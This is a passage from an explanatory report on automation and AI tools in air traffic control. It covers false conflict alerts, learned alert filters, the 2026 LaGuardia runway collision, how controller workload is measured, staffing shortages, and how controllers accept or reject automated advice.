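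None of the alerts without a response involved a loss of separation or similar error. When controllers did respond to a conflict, they acted before the alert 67% of the time. About a third of the alerts were so short that the problem must have resolved itself or the controller must have already solved it. The researchers estimated that 81–87% of conflict alerts were nuisance or unnecessary alerts.

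*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) is the most direct test of alert fatigue. It analysed 495 alerts, of which 45% were false, with rates from 28% to 58% at different centres. If false alerts cause a "cry wolf" effect, controllers at the centres with the most false alerts should miss more true ones or respond to them more slowly. Those centres had more alerts without a response, but the study found no evidence that these were true alerts or that responses were slower. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared. A conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, reports 497 alerts from five facilities, 47% of them false, and reaches the same conclusion.

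This is good evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against a small one. If 55% of the 495 alerts were true, each centre averaged about 54 true alerts. Missing 10% of them would mean about five misses and missing 5% about three, a difference that could easily be chance. The study also had no centre with very few false alerts, so if a false rate of 28% is already enough to make controllers less attentive, comparing these centres might not show it.

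The effect appears in laboratory studies such as *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, in which student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while an alerting system helped them watch for traffic conflicts. As the system gave more false alerts, the students complied with it less, and their tracking improved because they diverted less attention to the alerts.

The difference is probably that controllers have often seen the problem before the alert appears, because watching for conflicts is their main task. The students were busy with another task, so an alert could be their first sign of a conflict. Controllers can dismiss a false alert because they understand the traffic, without having learned to ignore alerts in general. Wickens and colleagues found an exception that fits this explanation. When a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the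 system to detect it but were also less likely to act on its alerts. The researchers saw no need for major changes to the algorithms but suggested modifying the system to help with these cases.

If a new tool takes over the search for conflicts, controllers may depend on alerts more than they did in 2009. The field results would then be a poor guide, and the laboratory results would be more relevant.

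Controllers can also mute an alert instead of ignoring it. Allendoerfer and colleagues mention an accident investigation that found somebody had muted a low-altitude alert speaker with paper and masking tape. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of controllers' associations, says nuisance alerts have led some air navigation service providers to switch off their safety systems completely.

False-alert rates vary widely between systems. Kearney, Li and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of alerting designs on air traffic controller's eye movement patterns*, give a false rate of 12% for COOPANS, a system that Ireland, Denmark, Sweden, Austria and Croatia share. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace over 11 months were false. That is about one alert a day. A controller there could go weeks without a false alert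 and still have good reason to expect the next alert to be false.

| Source | Where | Share of conflict alerts | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allendoerfer and colleagues | US en-route, approach and tower facilities | 81–87% | Nuisance or unnecessary alerts |
| Wickens and colleagues | Five en-route facilities | 45% | False alerts |
| Kearney and colleagues | COOPANS countries | 12% | False alerts |
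| *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* | West African upper airspace | 99% | False alerts |

Estimates of how many alerts are unnecessary depend as much on definitions as on the alerting systems. The FAA team's follow-up paper, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimates that 62% of en-route conflict alerts and 44% of those at other facilities were unnecessary, the same percentages that the 2007 report gives for alerts without a response. The team has therefore published both these figures and 81–87% as estimates of the share of unnecessary alerts.

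### Filtering alerts with a learned model

A machine-learned filter could hide alerts that look harmless. *A Bayesian Methodology for Estimating Uncertainty of Decisions in Safety-Critical Systems* (2010) describes a model that learned to classify radar cycles as alert or normal from 12 features, including the distances between the two aircraft in each direction. It averaged the results of many decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the data. In one example, two normal cycles interrupted a run of alert cycles, so a warning could flicker on the screen even if the model classified every cycle correctly.

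Suppose a filter removes 80% of the false alerts in the base-rate example and 1% of the true ones. About 200 false alerts and 98 true ones remain, so the share of alerts that are true rises from 9% to 33%. Controllers would probably welcome this, but the filter also hides one real conflict that the old system would have shown them.

Showing that such losses are rare takes a long time. By the 3/*n* rule, an ANSP would need 3,000 true alerts, none of them wrongly hidden, to rule out a loss rate above one in 1,000. A centre with five true alerts a day would need about 20 months to collect them, and would have to start counting again if it retrained the filter substantially.

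Developers also need to label the training data carefully. If they label every alert without a response as harmless, the filter learns to hide the kinds of alert that controllers already overlook, including any that warn of real conflicts. If they label alerts by whether separation was lost, an alert about a real conflict that the controller resolved is labeled a false alarm. Experts can replay each case and estimate what would have happened without the controller's action, but this is slow, and they may disagree about close cases.

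Letting the filter change how urgent an alert looks would be safer than letting it hide the alert. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended graded alerts, which become more obvious as the situation becomes more urgent. A learned model could help set the first grade, while a fixed rule would still trigger the strongest warning when two aircraft get very close. An error by the model would then delay the strongest warning but not remove it.

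### The LaGuardia collision

An alerting system can also fail because it lacks the data to detect a conflict. The tower at LaGuardia had ASDE-X, a surface surveillance system that combines radar with other sensors to warn controllers of runway conflicts. In March 2026, it gave no warning before the regional jet landing on runway 4 hit the fire truck. The collision killed the two pilots and seriously injured six other people.

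The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) explains why. Seven emergency vehicles were waiting close together near the runway on their way to another aircraft, and none had a transponder to broadcast its identity and position. The radar detected them only intermittently, and their echoes kept merging and separating. The display showed two targets instead of seven, and the system could not establish reliable tracks. Without a track for the truck, it could not predict that the truck's path would cross the jet's.

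Although ASDE-X did not warn the controllers, it did warn the drivers. It turned on red lights at the runway entrance 13 seconds before the controller cleared the vehicles to cross. The lights needed only the jet's track, because they warn anyone at the entrance that an aircraft is coming. They stayed red until about three seconds before the collision, when the truck was reaching the runway edge. The system is designed to switch them off two or three seconds before an aircraft reaches the intersection.

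| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:36:51 | The runway entrance lights turn red |
| 23:37:04 | The controller clears the vehicles to cross; the jet is about 130 feet above the ground |
| 23:37:07 | The truck's crew reads back the clearance and starts moving |
| 23:37:12 | The controller gives another aircraft an instruction, then tells the truck to stop |
| 23:37:17 | The jet's main wheels touch down |
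| 23:37:20 | The controller tells the truck to stop again; it is just over 100 feet from the runway |
| 23:37:21 | The entrance lights go out |
| About 23:37:24 | The jet hits the truck |

The preliminary report does not explain why the truck continued past the red lights. The controller had just given the crew a clearance, which contradicted the lights. One crew member heard "stop stop stop" on the radio but didn't know whom it was for. By the time he heard the truck's call sign and understood, the truck had entered the runway.

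It is hard to know how much an alert in the tower would have helped. An ASDE-X alert as soon as the truck moved would have come about five seconds before the controller started telling it to stop. Those seconds would have been valuable, but at 23:37:11 the truck was still about 410 feet from the runway, moving at only 10 knots, and could have stopped in time if the crew had understood and obeyed the first instruction. In *Deadly LaGuardia Airport crash investigation prompts Port Authority to install transponders*, Rick Castaldo, a retired FAA engineer who helped install earlier versions of the equipment, told CBS News that it was hard to say whether a transponder would have prevented the crash.

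The controller was also doing extra work, speaking on both the ground and runway frequencies. Two controllers were on duty, as scheduled, but the other was coordinating the emergency response. In August, ABC News' *FAA looking to fire LaGuardia air traffic controllers after deadly March collision* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the FAA wanted to dismiss two controllers who had gone home early that night.

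Missing vehicle transponders were a known weakness. In May 2025, the FAA had encouraged airports to fit them but had not required it. CBS News' *LaGuardia runway crash highlights importance of transponders on airport vehicles* describes a survey in which 26 of the 35 airports with ASDE-X said they used at least some. LaGuardia's operator now plans to install them at its three major airports, and the FAA has accelerated a programme to equip about 1,900 of its own vehicles.

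A better prediction algorithm, with or without machine learning, would not have fixed the missing tracks. But the designers could make the system warn controllers when it can't track vehicles near a runway. Without that warning, controllers can't tell whether the alarm is silent because the runway is clear or because the system has lost track of a fire truck.

### What an ANSP should track

An ANSP can measure alerts in five main ways, but each measure can hide a problem.

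| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per controller-hour | How often alerts interrupt the work | Six alerts in two minutes, if the rest of the hour is quiet; one pair of aircraft setting off the same alert repeatedly |
| Share acted on | Whether controllers still use alerts | Action taken before the alert; alerts that needed no action |
| Response time | Whether reactions are slowing | True alerts that got no response at all; time spent thinking before speaking |
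| Misses | Conflicts the system failed to detect | Conflicts that controllers solved without an alert; conflicts absent from the surveillance data |
| Suppressed alerts | Which alerts controllers or engineers turn off | Muted speakers; cases in which a suppressed conflict later became dangerous |

The share of alerts that controllers act on is especially easy to misread. Suppose a centre has 100 alerts in a month, 40 of them for real conflicts. Controllers solve 27 of those conflicts before the alert and the other 13 after it. They act after only 13% of alerts, yet they have dealt with every real conflict. The next month, with the same totals, they solve 25 before the alert and 10 after it, and miss five. The share falls only to 10%. The centre should therefore count the real conflicts that controllers did not act on either before or after the alert. This requires reviewing a sample of alerts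 using radar data and voice recordings, as the FAA researchers did.

A target for the share acted on could make things worse, because controllers could meet it by giving pilots unnecessary instructions.

Response time is difficult to measure because a controller may recognise a conflict before the alert. *A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications* explains that operational data don't show when this recognition happens. A controller who speaks eight seconds after an alert may have reacted to it, or may have noticed the problem a minute earlier and waited for a gap on the radio. Averages across thousands of alerts can still show a change in response time, provided the centre separates alerts that gave the controller new information from those that didn't.

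The centre can find misses by checking which losses of separation from its radar-track search had no alert or had one that came too late. This search would not have reliably found the truck at LaGuardia, because the surveillance data did not contain a reliable track of it. To find such cases, the centre has to compare the tracks with other records, such as video, radio recordings and vehicle logs.

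Suppressing an alert is sometimes harmless, for example when the controller has already dealt with the conflict. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended that suppression work like a snooze button, with the alert returning if the situation meets further criteria. The centre should also record when any part of the alerting system is out of service, so that a lack of alerts during an outage isn't mistaken for a lack of conflicts. The visual conflict alert was out of service during maintenance on the night of the Überlingen collision in 2002.

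## Measuring controller workload and how AI changes it

A controller can check a suggestion or respond to an alert only if handling the rest of the traffic leaves enough time. Many claims about AI in air traffic control are therefore claims about workload, the effort that a controller's tasks require. For example, WWNO reported that Duffy said at SMART's launch that it would "reduce stress on air traffic controllers", a claim that nobody can test by counting aircraft.

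Suppose two sectors each hold 12 aircraft. In the first, all 12 are cruising on parallel routes or at different heights. In the second, five are climbing away from one airport, four are descending towards another, and three are crossing between them. The second sector is more complex because more of its flight paths interact. Both contain 66 possible pairs of aircraft, but the first controller may need to watch only two or three pairs, while the second has to watch 15 or 20. Workload also depends on the person. The second sector may exhaust a newly qualified controller, or one working a sixth straight day, but feel manageably busy to an experienced, rested colleague.

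Planners who limit traffic by count have to adjust the limit when traffic is harder to handle. *Methods to Describe Sector Capacity* gives the example of a sector that can take 45 aircraft an hour in smooth, level traffic. Planners might cut the limit to 38 because traffic arrives in waves, or to 30 if a seasonal airport will add many climbs and descents. IFATCA quotes a definition of capacity as the most aircraft a sector's controllers can handle with an acceptable workload. To use it, an ANSP has to decide how to measure workload and how much is acceptable.

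### Adding up the tasks

EUROCONTROL's CAPAN method measures controller workload in minutes. A computer simulates a day's traffic through a sector, and each event, such as an aircraft's first radio call, triggers tasks that take a set number of seconds. According to Russo's *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology*, a sector reaches its capacity when these tasks fill 70% of a controller's hour, or 42 minutes. The other 30% is for recovery and for work that the model can't tie to an event, such as general monitoring of the radar screen. EUROCONTROL settled on 70% by tuning the model alongside simulations with people.

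The table shows an invented hour for a tactical controller who handles 30 aircraft.

| Task | Count | Seconds each | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and last radio calls | 60 | 12 | 720 |
| Searching for conflicts when an aircraft enters | 30 | 20 | 600 |
| Updating flight data | 60 | 6 | 360 |
| Climb and descent instructions | 24 | 15 | 360 |
| Solving conflicts | 8 | 45 | 360 |
| Coordinating with other sectors | 10 | 18 | 180 |
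| **Total** | | | **2,580** |

The total is 43 minutes, or 72% of the hour, which counts as overload under CAPAN. If a tool takes over the search for conflicts, the total falls to 33 minutes, or 55%. If the controller then spends eight seconds checking the tool's result for each aircraft, the total rises to 37 minutes, or 62%. If each check takes 20 seconds, the tool saves no time.

The ANSP could use the saved time to accept more traffic. Calls and data updates increase in proportion to the number of aircraft, but conflicts increase roughly with the square of that number, because each new aircraft can conflict with all the others. On that assumption, the eight-second version of the tool raises the maximum traffic that fits into 42 minutes from 29 to 33 aircraft an hour.

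These results are less exact than they look. *Pessimistic Sector Capacity Estimation* (Flynn, Benkouar and Christien, 2003) compared ways of calculating capacity for 14 Maastricht sectors, using traffic from one day in July 2001. For one sector, CAPAN gave 36 aircraft an hour when it used the busiest hour, and 49 when it fitted a curve to the whole day. The same number of flights could produce quite different workloads, depending on how complex the traffic was. Because controllers have to cope with the hard hours as well as the average ones, the researchers suggested discarding the easier half of the results before fitting the curve, which gave 42.

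The task times are another source of error, because an observer can time a 12-second radio call but not the thinking that came before it. The FAA's early model allowed 36 seconds of work per aircraft, a figure that came from observers who sat behind controllers with stopwatches, as Vern Payne explained for the agency at a workshop recorded in ICAO's *Airspace Capacity* (2025). Italy's controllers' association timed tasks at Catania's tower to compare ordinary airline traffic with traffic flown by sight, according to IFATCA's *ANACNA's approach to VFR capacity* (2024).

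The threshold is also debatable. The FAA uses 90%, or 54 minutes of each hour. Payne justified this by saying that the FAA's automation relieves controllers of other duties, such as coordinating flight plans, and leaves them more time to separate aircraft. The FAA's 90% and EUROCONTROL's 70% may not cover the same tasks, so the 12-minute gap doesn't prove that American controllers work harder.

A more basic problem for this method is that when an AI tool takes over the conflict search, the controller still has to watch both the traffic and the tool. Much of that effort belongs to the 30% that CAPAN doesn't count. The model can therefore show ten minutes less work when part of that work has only shifted to tasks it leaves out. An ANSP that wants to use CAPAN for a sector with AI would have to retest whether 70% is still the right limit.

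### Ratings and body signals

Researchers can also ask controllers how hard they are working. In Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA), a controller presses one of five buttons every few minutes, from 1 for underused to 5 for overloaded. The ratings show when workload was high, but giving them is an extra task that controllers are most likely to skip when they are busiest. If a controller gives eight ratings of 3 and misses two prompts that would have been 5s, the recorded average is 3.0 instead of 3.4. Researchers should therefore treat a missed prompt as possible evidence of high workload.

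The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) avoids the interruption because people fill it in afterwards. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how badly they think they performed, usually from 0 to 100. In the original version, they also choose the more important scale in each of the 15 possible pairs, and each scale's weight is the number of times they chose it.

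Suppose a controller gives 80 for mental demand, 10 for physical demand, 70 for time pressure, 70 for effort, 40 for frustration and 30 for performance. The plain average is 50. If the weights are 5, 0, 4, 3, 1 and 2 in the same order, the weighted score is 66. Both scores describe the same experience, so a weighted score from one trial isn't comparable with an unweighted score from another. Many researchers now leave out the weights because the comparisons used to set them take time and have no clear benefit, according to *Synthetic TLX* (2026).

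A single score for an hour also depends on the controller's memory. A controller who had 50 calm minutes and 10 frightening ones has to combine them into one number, and two people may do it differently.

*Synthetic TLX* describes a way to predict workload ratings with simulated agents before any person attempts the task. A designer could use these predictions to choose which screen layout to test first. The predictions can't show that a tool reduced real controllers' workload, because no controller has used it.

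Body signals can be used to measure workload without relying on a controller's opinion or memory. Under mental effort, the heart tends to beat more regularly, the pupils widen, and the pattern of electrical activity in the brain changes. *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (2025) cites studies that used heart rate in real and simulated flight, eye tracking for people supervising several remote towers, and brain signals during simulated air traffic control. But pupils also respond to screen brightness, and talking changes breathing and therefore the heartbeat, which matters because controllers talk more when they are busier. The signals are most useful for comparing the same controller in similar conditions, and much less useful for judging whether one controller is closer to the limit than another.

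Another option is to estimate workload from the instructions controllers give, the subject of *Multimodal Deep Learning for ATCO Command Lifecycle Modeling and Workload Prediction* (2025). Control centres already record these instructions, so controllers don't have to wear sensors. But if a new tool halves the number of instructions, the estimate will probably fall even if controllers are working harder to check the tool. Before relying on the estimate, the developers would need to compare it with workload ratings from controllers who use the tool.

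### A lower average and a harder job

Suppose a controller does six minutes of countable work in every ten, or 36 minutes an hour. A new tool solves the routine conflicts, so the first four ten-minute periods need four minutes of work each. Then a storm closes a route, the tool stops giving suggestions, and the controller has to solve several conflicts without having followed how they developed. That period needs nine minutes of work, and the last one needs five. The hourly total drops from 36 minutes to 30, but the busiest period goes from 60% full to 90%.

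An overseer who saw only the hourly average would call this an improvement. Maastricht limits how many aircraft may enter a sector in any 20 minutes as well as in an hour, according to Eileen Senger, a controller there. These limits catch bursts of traffic but not this problem, because the number of aircraft stayed the same while the controller's share of the work jumped.

Quiet periods also carry a risk. CAPAN classes workload of up to 17% of the hour as "very light load" but sets no minimum. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth simulated radar watching by having volunteers watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. His task was far duller than working a live sector, where a controller has reasons to stay interested.

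In an experiment published in 2001 that was closer to the real job, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman had working controllers either control simulated traffic or only monitor it. In heavy traffic, the controllers were worse at detecting conflicts when they only monitored. Perhaps giving instructions helps controllers remember where each aircraft is going. That seems more likely than boredom, since they had plenty to look at. If it is right, a tool that issues the instructions could weaken the controller's picture of the traffic even in a busy sector.

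This is a problem for the plan to let ARGOS carry out its own solutions at night. Night traffic is a sensible first use because there are fewer aircraft to endanger, but the person overseeing the system is also sleepiest then and has the least to do. A centre could have controllers solve some conflicts themselves, or give them shorter turns at the screen, but both would use up some of the staff time the system was supposed to save.

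In a survey published by EASA (2025), aviation professionals also worried that people would gradually lose knowledge and ability if AI took over their tasks. Their average acceptance of eight hypothetical AI uses was 4.4 out of 7, and about two-thirds rejected at least one. The survey measured opinions, so an ANSP can't use it to estimate how quickly controllers' skills would fade.

### What a trial would have to show

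DLR reported that teams of controllers and its digital controller handled up to 25% more traffic. This is evidence of greater capacity, though supporters often offer this kind of evidence to show that AI reduces controllers' workload. If a tool cuts the work per aircraft by 20% and the sector then takes 25% more aircraft, the controller's total work is unchanged (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). To show that a tool reduces workload, a trial has to compare workload with and without it at the same traffic level.

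The same controllers should work both versions, half of them starting with the tool and half without, because people learn the traffic as they go. Small trials still leave a lot of doubt. If 12 controllers give ISA ratings, and the change between versions varies from person to person with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the margin of error on the average change is about half a point either way. An average improvement of 0.4 points on the five-point scale could therefore easily be chance. The trial should also include a period in which the tool fails, since workload is likely to peak then.

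No operational experience exists yet with systems that make a controller's decisions. The Project Bluebird team writes in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) that no system in use automates those decisions, and that ARGOS, the closest, is still a prototype.

Advisory tools are already in service, but their operators mostly promote results about traffic. NATS compared landings and delays before and after it introduced Pairwise separation at Heathrow, and the FAA reports totals for SMART in flights, minutes and gallons of fuel. Neither set of figures shows whether controllers' work became easier. An ANSP that introduces a tool to make controllers' work easier should also publish a comparison of workload before and after.

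Such a comparison is difficult because supervisors split and merge sectors in response to workload. Suppose a centre splits a sector whenever its controllers are busy for 60% of the hour. If a tool reduces the work per aircraft, the supervisor will leave sectors merged for longer, and each controller's average workload may change little. The benefit would appear as fewer open sectors and perhaps more breaks. The centre therefore needs to record how many controllers were working, how much traffic each handled and how hard they found the work.

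### Too few controllers

American controllers would use these tools in an understaffed system. The FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* sets a target of 12,563 controllers. About 11,000 were fully certified in April 2026, 12% below the target, and another 4,000 were in training.

The gap would be 25% under the previous target of 14,633. Most of the cut of 2,070 controllers seems to come from a change in the "availability factor", the number by which the FAA multiplies the staff it needs on duty to allow for leave, training and other duties. The FAA lowered this factor from 2.14 to 1.87, which would account for about 1,800 of the 2,070 if the target is proportional to the factor.

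The National Air Traffic Controllers Association objects to the model behind the new staffing target. The FAA calculates staffing from traffic data, while the union prefers a model it helped develop, which also draws on surveys of facility leaders (Tuquero, 2026, *Did Trump's FAA slash the staffing target for air traffic control?*). A National Academies committee recommended the FAA's approach because the other model can't forecast staffing from expected traffic. The union calls the FAA's plan a "failed approach to controller staffing" and blames a similar one 12 years ago for today's shortage (Niles, *Union Says Peak Controller Hiring Will Continue*).

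Because the FAA didn't follow the model, that history is weak evidence against it. Between 2013 and 2023, the agency hired only two-thirds of the controllers its models called for, according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA cuts target for air traffic control staffing*. The National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025) also distinguishes between a flawed model and a plan that nobody carried out. Still, a lower target makes the current shortage look smaller without adding any controllers.

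Controllers have covered the gap with overtime. According to The Spokesman-Review, they averaged 167 hours of overtime each in 2024, equal to about 21 eight-hour shifts and 126 hours more than in 2013. Overtime cost $259 million in fiscal year 2025. The FAA says that recent levels "far exceed any reasonable use of mandatory overtime" and that chronic overtime causes fatigue and burnout.

An FAA-commissioned panel of sleep experts listed 58 ways to reduce the risk of fatigue, according to Robards. In 2024 the FAA and the controllers' union, NATCA, agreed on ten hours off between shifts, 12 hours off before and after a midnight shift, and a limit on consecutive overtime. They loosened these rules for the 2026 schedules because of the staff shortage. FLYING's *FAA Modifies Rest Rules for Air Traffic Controllers* reports that controllers still get 12 hours off after a midnight shift, so the 12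 hours before it must have changed. NATCA's *Member Update July 14 2026 BWS Fatigue Rules Update* (2025) is confusing on this point because it describes a pause in the 12 hours after a midnight shift and then lists that same rest period as unchanged.

A controller who finishes at noon and returns at ten in the evening has ten hours off, but at a time of day when most people sleep badly. The controller may then spend the night short of sleep, supervising software in an almost empty sector. Workload ratings from rested volunteers on a weekday afternoon would be weak evidence of how well the controller would perform.

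### Relief or more traffic

The FAA expects that using airspace more strategically, with tools like SMART, will increase the amount of traffic it can handle and reduce controllers' workload, stress and fatigue. The airlines' trade association told WWNO that SMART could "increase capacity". A tool can do some of each, but an ANSP can't use the same saved minute both to handle more traffic and to reduce workload. In the task-time example, the controller can have 37 minutes of task time in an hour with 30 aircraft, or the full 42 minutes with 33.

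There is reason to expect that more traffic will take up much of the gain. Payne told the ICAO workshop that the FAA reviews a sector's declared capacity when the sector gains significant new capabilities, and he defended the agency's 90% threshold by pointing to the duties that automation had already removed. So at least some of the time saved by earlier automation now supports a higher limit on separation work. However, the National Academies note that the FAA limits flights when it is short of staff, so a tool that lets the same staff safely handle more traffic would cut delays, and passengers have a fair claim to that benefit.

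The FAA also wants controllers to spend more of each shift controlling traffic. They average about four hours in an eight-hour shift, down from 4.7 in 2008, and the agency believes better scheduling could raise this to more than five, enough to meet its staffing target. FAA Administrator Bedford is withholding the last 2.8% of a pay rise that Congress approved until the agency uses its existing workforce better, according to Wagner (2026), in *Air traffic controllers are still waiting on 2.8% of their congressionally approved pay raise*.

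Better scheduling could reduce overtime, which would help with fatigue. But it could also cancel the relief a tool provides if controllers end up working more hours of each shift. A controller who works four hours at 43 minutes of tasks an hour does 172 minutes of tasks in a shift. If the tool cuts that to 37 minutes an hour but the controller works five hours, the total rises to 185 minutes, or 8% more.

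Payne advised ANSPs that introduce freer routing to be conservative about capacity at first and raise it as they gain experience. The FAA could treat AI tools the same way. It could keep a sector's limit at 29 aircraft for the first six months, publish the changes in workload, overtime and time at the screen, and only then decide whether to raise the limit to 33.

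## When people accept, reject or over-rely on automated advice

A controller who has time to check a suggestion may still accept a bad one. Researchers call it complacency when people stop looking for problems because a tool usually finds them, and automation bias when people follow a tool's advice despite signs that it is wrong. People also reject good advice, which can leave a conflict unresolved for longer. Human review adds safety only if controllers accept good suggestions more often than bad ones.

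### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs time, skill, and information from outside the tool to tell good suggestions from bad. The reviewer also needs the authority to reject suggestions and protection from penalties for doing so. The phrase "the human decides" covers only that authority.

The table applies these conditions to two invented suggestions. The first, from a heading tool, is for a tactical controller to turn an aircraft 15 degrees right so that it passes behind another in six minutes. The second, from a planning tool, is for a traffic manager to send a flight around a storm two hours from now.

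| Condition | The turn | The reroute |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Seconds, between radio calls | Perhaps half an hour |
| Independent information | What pilots have just said; the controller's memory of recent instructions | Colleagues at other facilities; a second weather forecast, if there is one |
| Skill | High, if the controller still solves conflicts by hand | High on local conditions, low on whether the new route really saves ten minutes |
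| Authority to refuse | Complete, because the controller gives the instruction | Real, though other facilities may be waiting for an answer |
| No penalty for refusing | Doubtful if managers count refusals | Doubtful, because a refusal can show up as delay |

The main weakness in the first case is lack of time. In a few seconds, the controller can see whether the turn takes one aircraft behind the other, but probably not whether it creates a conflict with a third aircraft eight minutes later.

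The traffic manager has more time but, when unsure about a suggested reroute, has a reason to accept it. Refusing a good reroute delays a flight by a number of minutes that the airline can quote, while accepting a bad one makes another sector busier, which probably nobody will trace back to the manager.

Controllers already deal with imperfect tools. For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed and interviewed controllers in two UK operations rooms. The controllers knew from experience and from each other which unusual situations required checking a tool. When in doubt, they compared one tool with another, and they were trained never to rely on tools alone. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), another study of UK controllers, concludes that an AI tool can be useful without being perfectly dependable, as long as controllers can recognise where it is unreliable.

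That is a reasonable standard, but a learned model makes it harder to meet. Controllers learn a tool's weak spots over months of use, and a retrained model may have different ones. After each update, the centre would have to find out what had changed and tell controllers.

The experiments below all concern conflicts between aircraft, so they are only indirect evidence about people who review reroutes.

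### When the aid misses a conflict

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced controllers an aid that detected conflicts in simulated Free Flight traffic, where pilots share responsibility for separation. In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it than without it. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it.

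The likely reason is that a controller without an aid has to search all the traffic, while a controller with a good one looks mostly where it points. If the aid misses a conflict, nobody may be searching that part of the screen. Searching less may also be part of why workload fell in the first experiment. A controller who keeps searching as thoroughly as before gets little relief from the aid, so reduced searching probably accounts for some of the benefit as well as some of the danger.

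Controllers can do worse on the conflicts an aid gets wrong and still do better overall. For example, controllers working alone might detect 95% of conflicts in time. With an aid that finds 99%, they might deal with every conflict it shows them but notice only half of those it misses, which would bring the total caught to 99.5%. If the aid found only 90%, the total would be 95%, the same as without it, and with a less reliable aid they would do worse than alone. An ANSP therefore needs to know both how often a tool misses conflicts and how often its own controllers notice those misses.

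A second aid can help people notice a failure. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 participants in simulated air traffic control. One form of automation highlighted conflicts and near misses but left people to solve them, while the other solved conflicts itself. Participants had one or both forms, and the automation failed once.

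| What participants had | What failed | Share who missed the failure, compared with the solver alone |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting and solver | Solver only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and solver | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

When only the solver failed, participants who also had the highlighting noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than those with the solver alone. That is a large gain in a job where conflict alerts come about two minutes ahead. But when the highlighting also failed, participants who had it did worse than those who didn't, apparently because they relied on it to tell them where to look.

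The participants who had only the highlighting were the most likely to miss its failure, even though it was the less autonomous tool. This is another reason not to treat EASA's levels as a measure of danger.

Two aids that use the same data can also fail together, as SMART and its data platform could. One faulty radar feed might cause errors in both the highlighting and the solver's output.

### Rejecting one's own solutions

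Much of the worry about advisory tools has been that controllers would refuse to use them. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes a test of this that Westin ran with Brian Hilburn and Clark Borst. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first solved conflicts by hand in two-minute simulations. Each controller saw every conflict four times, but the researchers rotated the traffic and renamed the waypoints so that the repeats looked new.

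In the fourth week, the controllers returned and worked with what they believed was an automated adviser, though no algorithm generated its suggestions. Half were recordings of the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict, and half were a colleague's different but workable solution. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each one.

They accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They responded to their own in 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 5.9 seconds for their colleagues'. Afterwards they said they had not recognised any of the suggestions as theirs.

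The 25% they rejected may not reflect a bias against machines, because people don't always solve a problem the same way twice. In a later analysis, Westin found that controllers were consistent about broad strategy, such as whether to turn one aircraft in front of the other or behind it, but inconsistent about details such as turning left or right. Some of them had probably changed their minds since the first week. He also ran an experiment in which five controllers received advice labelled as coming from a person or from a machine. They slightly preferred the human adviser in questionnaires, but their behaviour in the simulation showed no such preference, though five people are too few to rule out a bias.

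The controllers accepted 74.6% of suggestions in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic. The researchers thought that controllers under time pressure may not have evaluated the advice fully. If so, controllers review advice least carefully when the traffic is most demanding. Two other explanations are possible. Every suggestion was workable, so accepting one and moving on was a sensible choice for a busy controller. The heavy and light scenarios also contained different conflicts, and the advice may have suited some of them better.

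The researchers also varied what happened if the controller did nothing. In one version the suggestion lapsed after 15 seconds, and in the other the system carried it out. The default made no detectable difference, perhaps because controllers nearly always answered in time. It could matter a great deal on a real night shift, with one person watching several quiet sectors, because a distracted or drowsy controller would approve every suggestion by not responding if the system acted by default.

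The experiment was artificial in other ways. Traffic moved at four times its real speed, controllers couldn't change an aircraft's altitude, and they averaged only two and a half years' experience. More importantly for oversight, the researchers never offered dangerous advice, so the acceptance rates describe preferences and can't show whether controllers would have caught a mistake.

An adviser that imitates each controller might therefore be popular without being safer, and it could weaken review. A controller who tends to overlook slow overtaking conflicts would get advice from a model trained on their own decisions, so the model may miss those conflicts too. Its suggestions would also look familiar, which could easily lead the controller to accept them without good reason.

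### Explanations and better decisions

The European project MAHALO repeated the idea with real machine learning and added explanations. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports the project's simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom gave usable data. The suggestions came from three sources. One imitated the individual controller, another imitated the group, and the third was a model trained by reinforcement learning to avoid conflicts with small detours, regardless of what the controllers preferred.

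Each suggestion came with one of three levels of explanation. Controllers saw the suggested heading alone, the heading with a diagram of safe and unsafe directions, or the heading and diagram with a sentence about the solution that gave the system's target distance.

The researchers expected more explanation to make controllers readier to accept advice. They found no significant overall effect, and acceptance tended to be lower with more explanation. In one Swedish scenario, the optimising model's target separation between aircraft was about 10.5 nautical miles. With the fullest explanation, controllers whose usual margins were closest to that figure changed the resulting distance by a median of 1.05 miles, compared with 3.24 miles for those whose margins were further from it. The explanation had shown this second group that the system's target was larger than their own.

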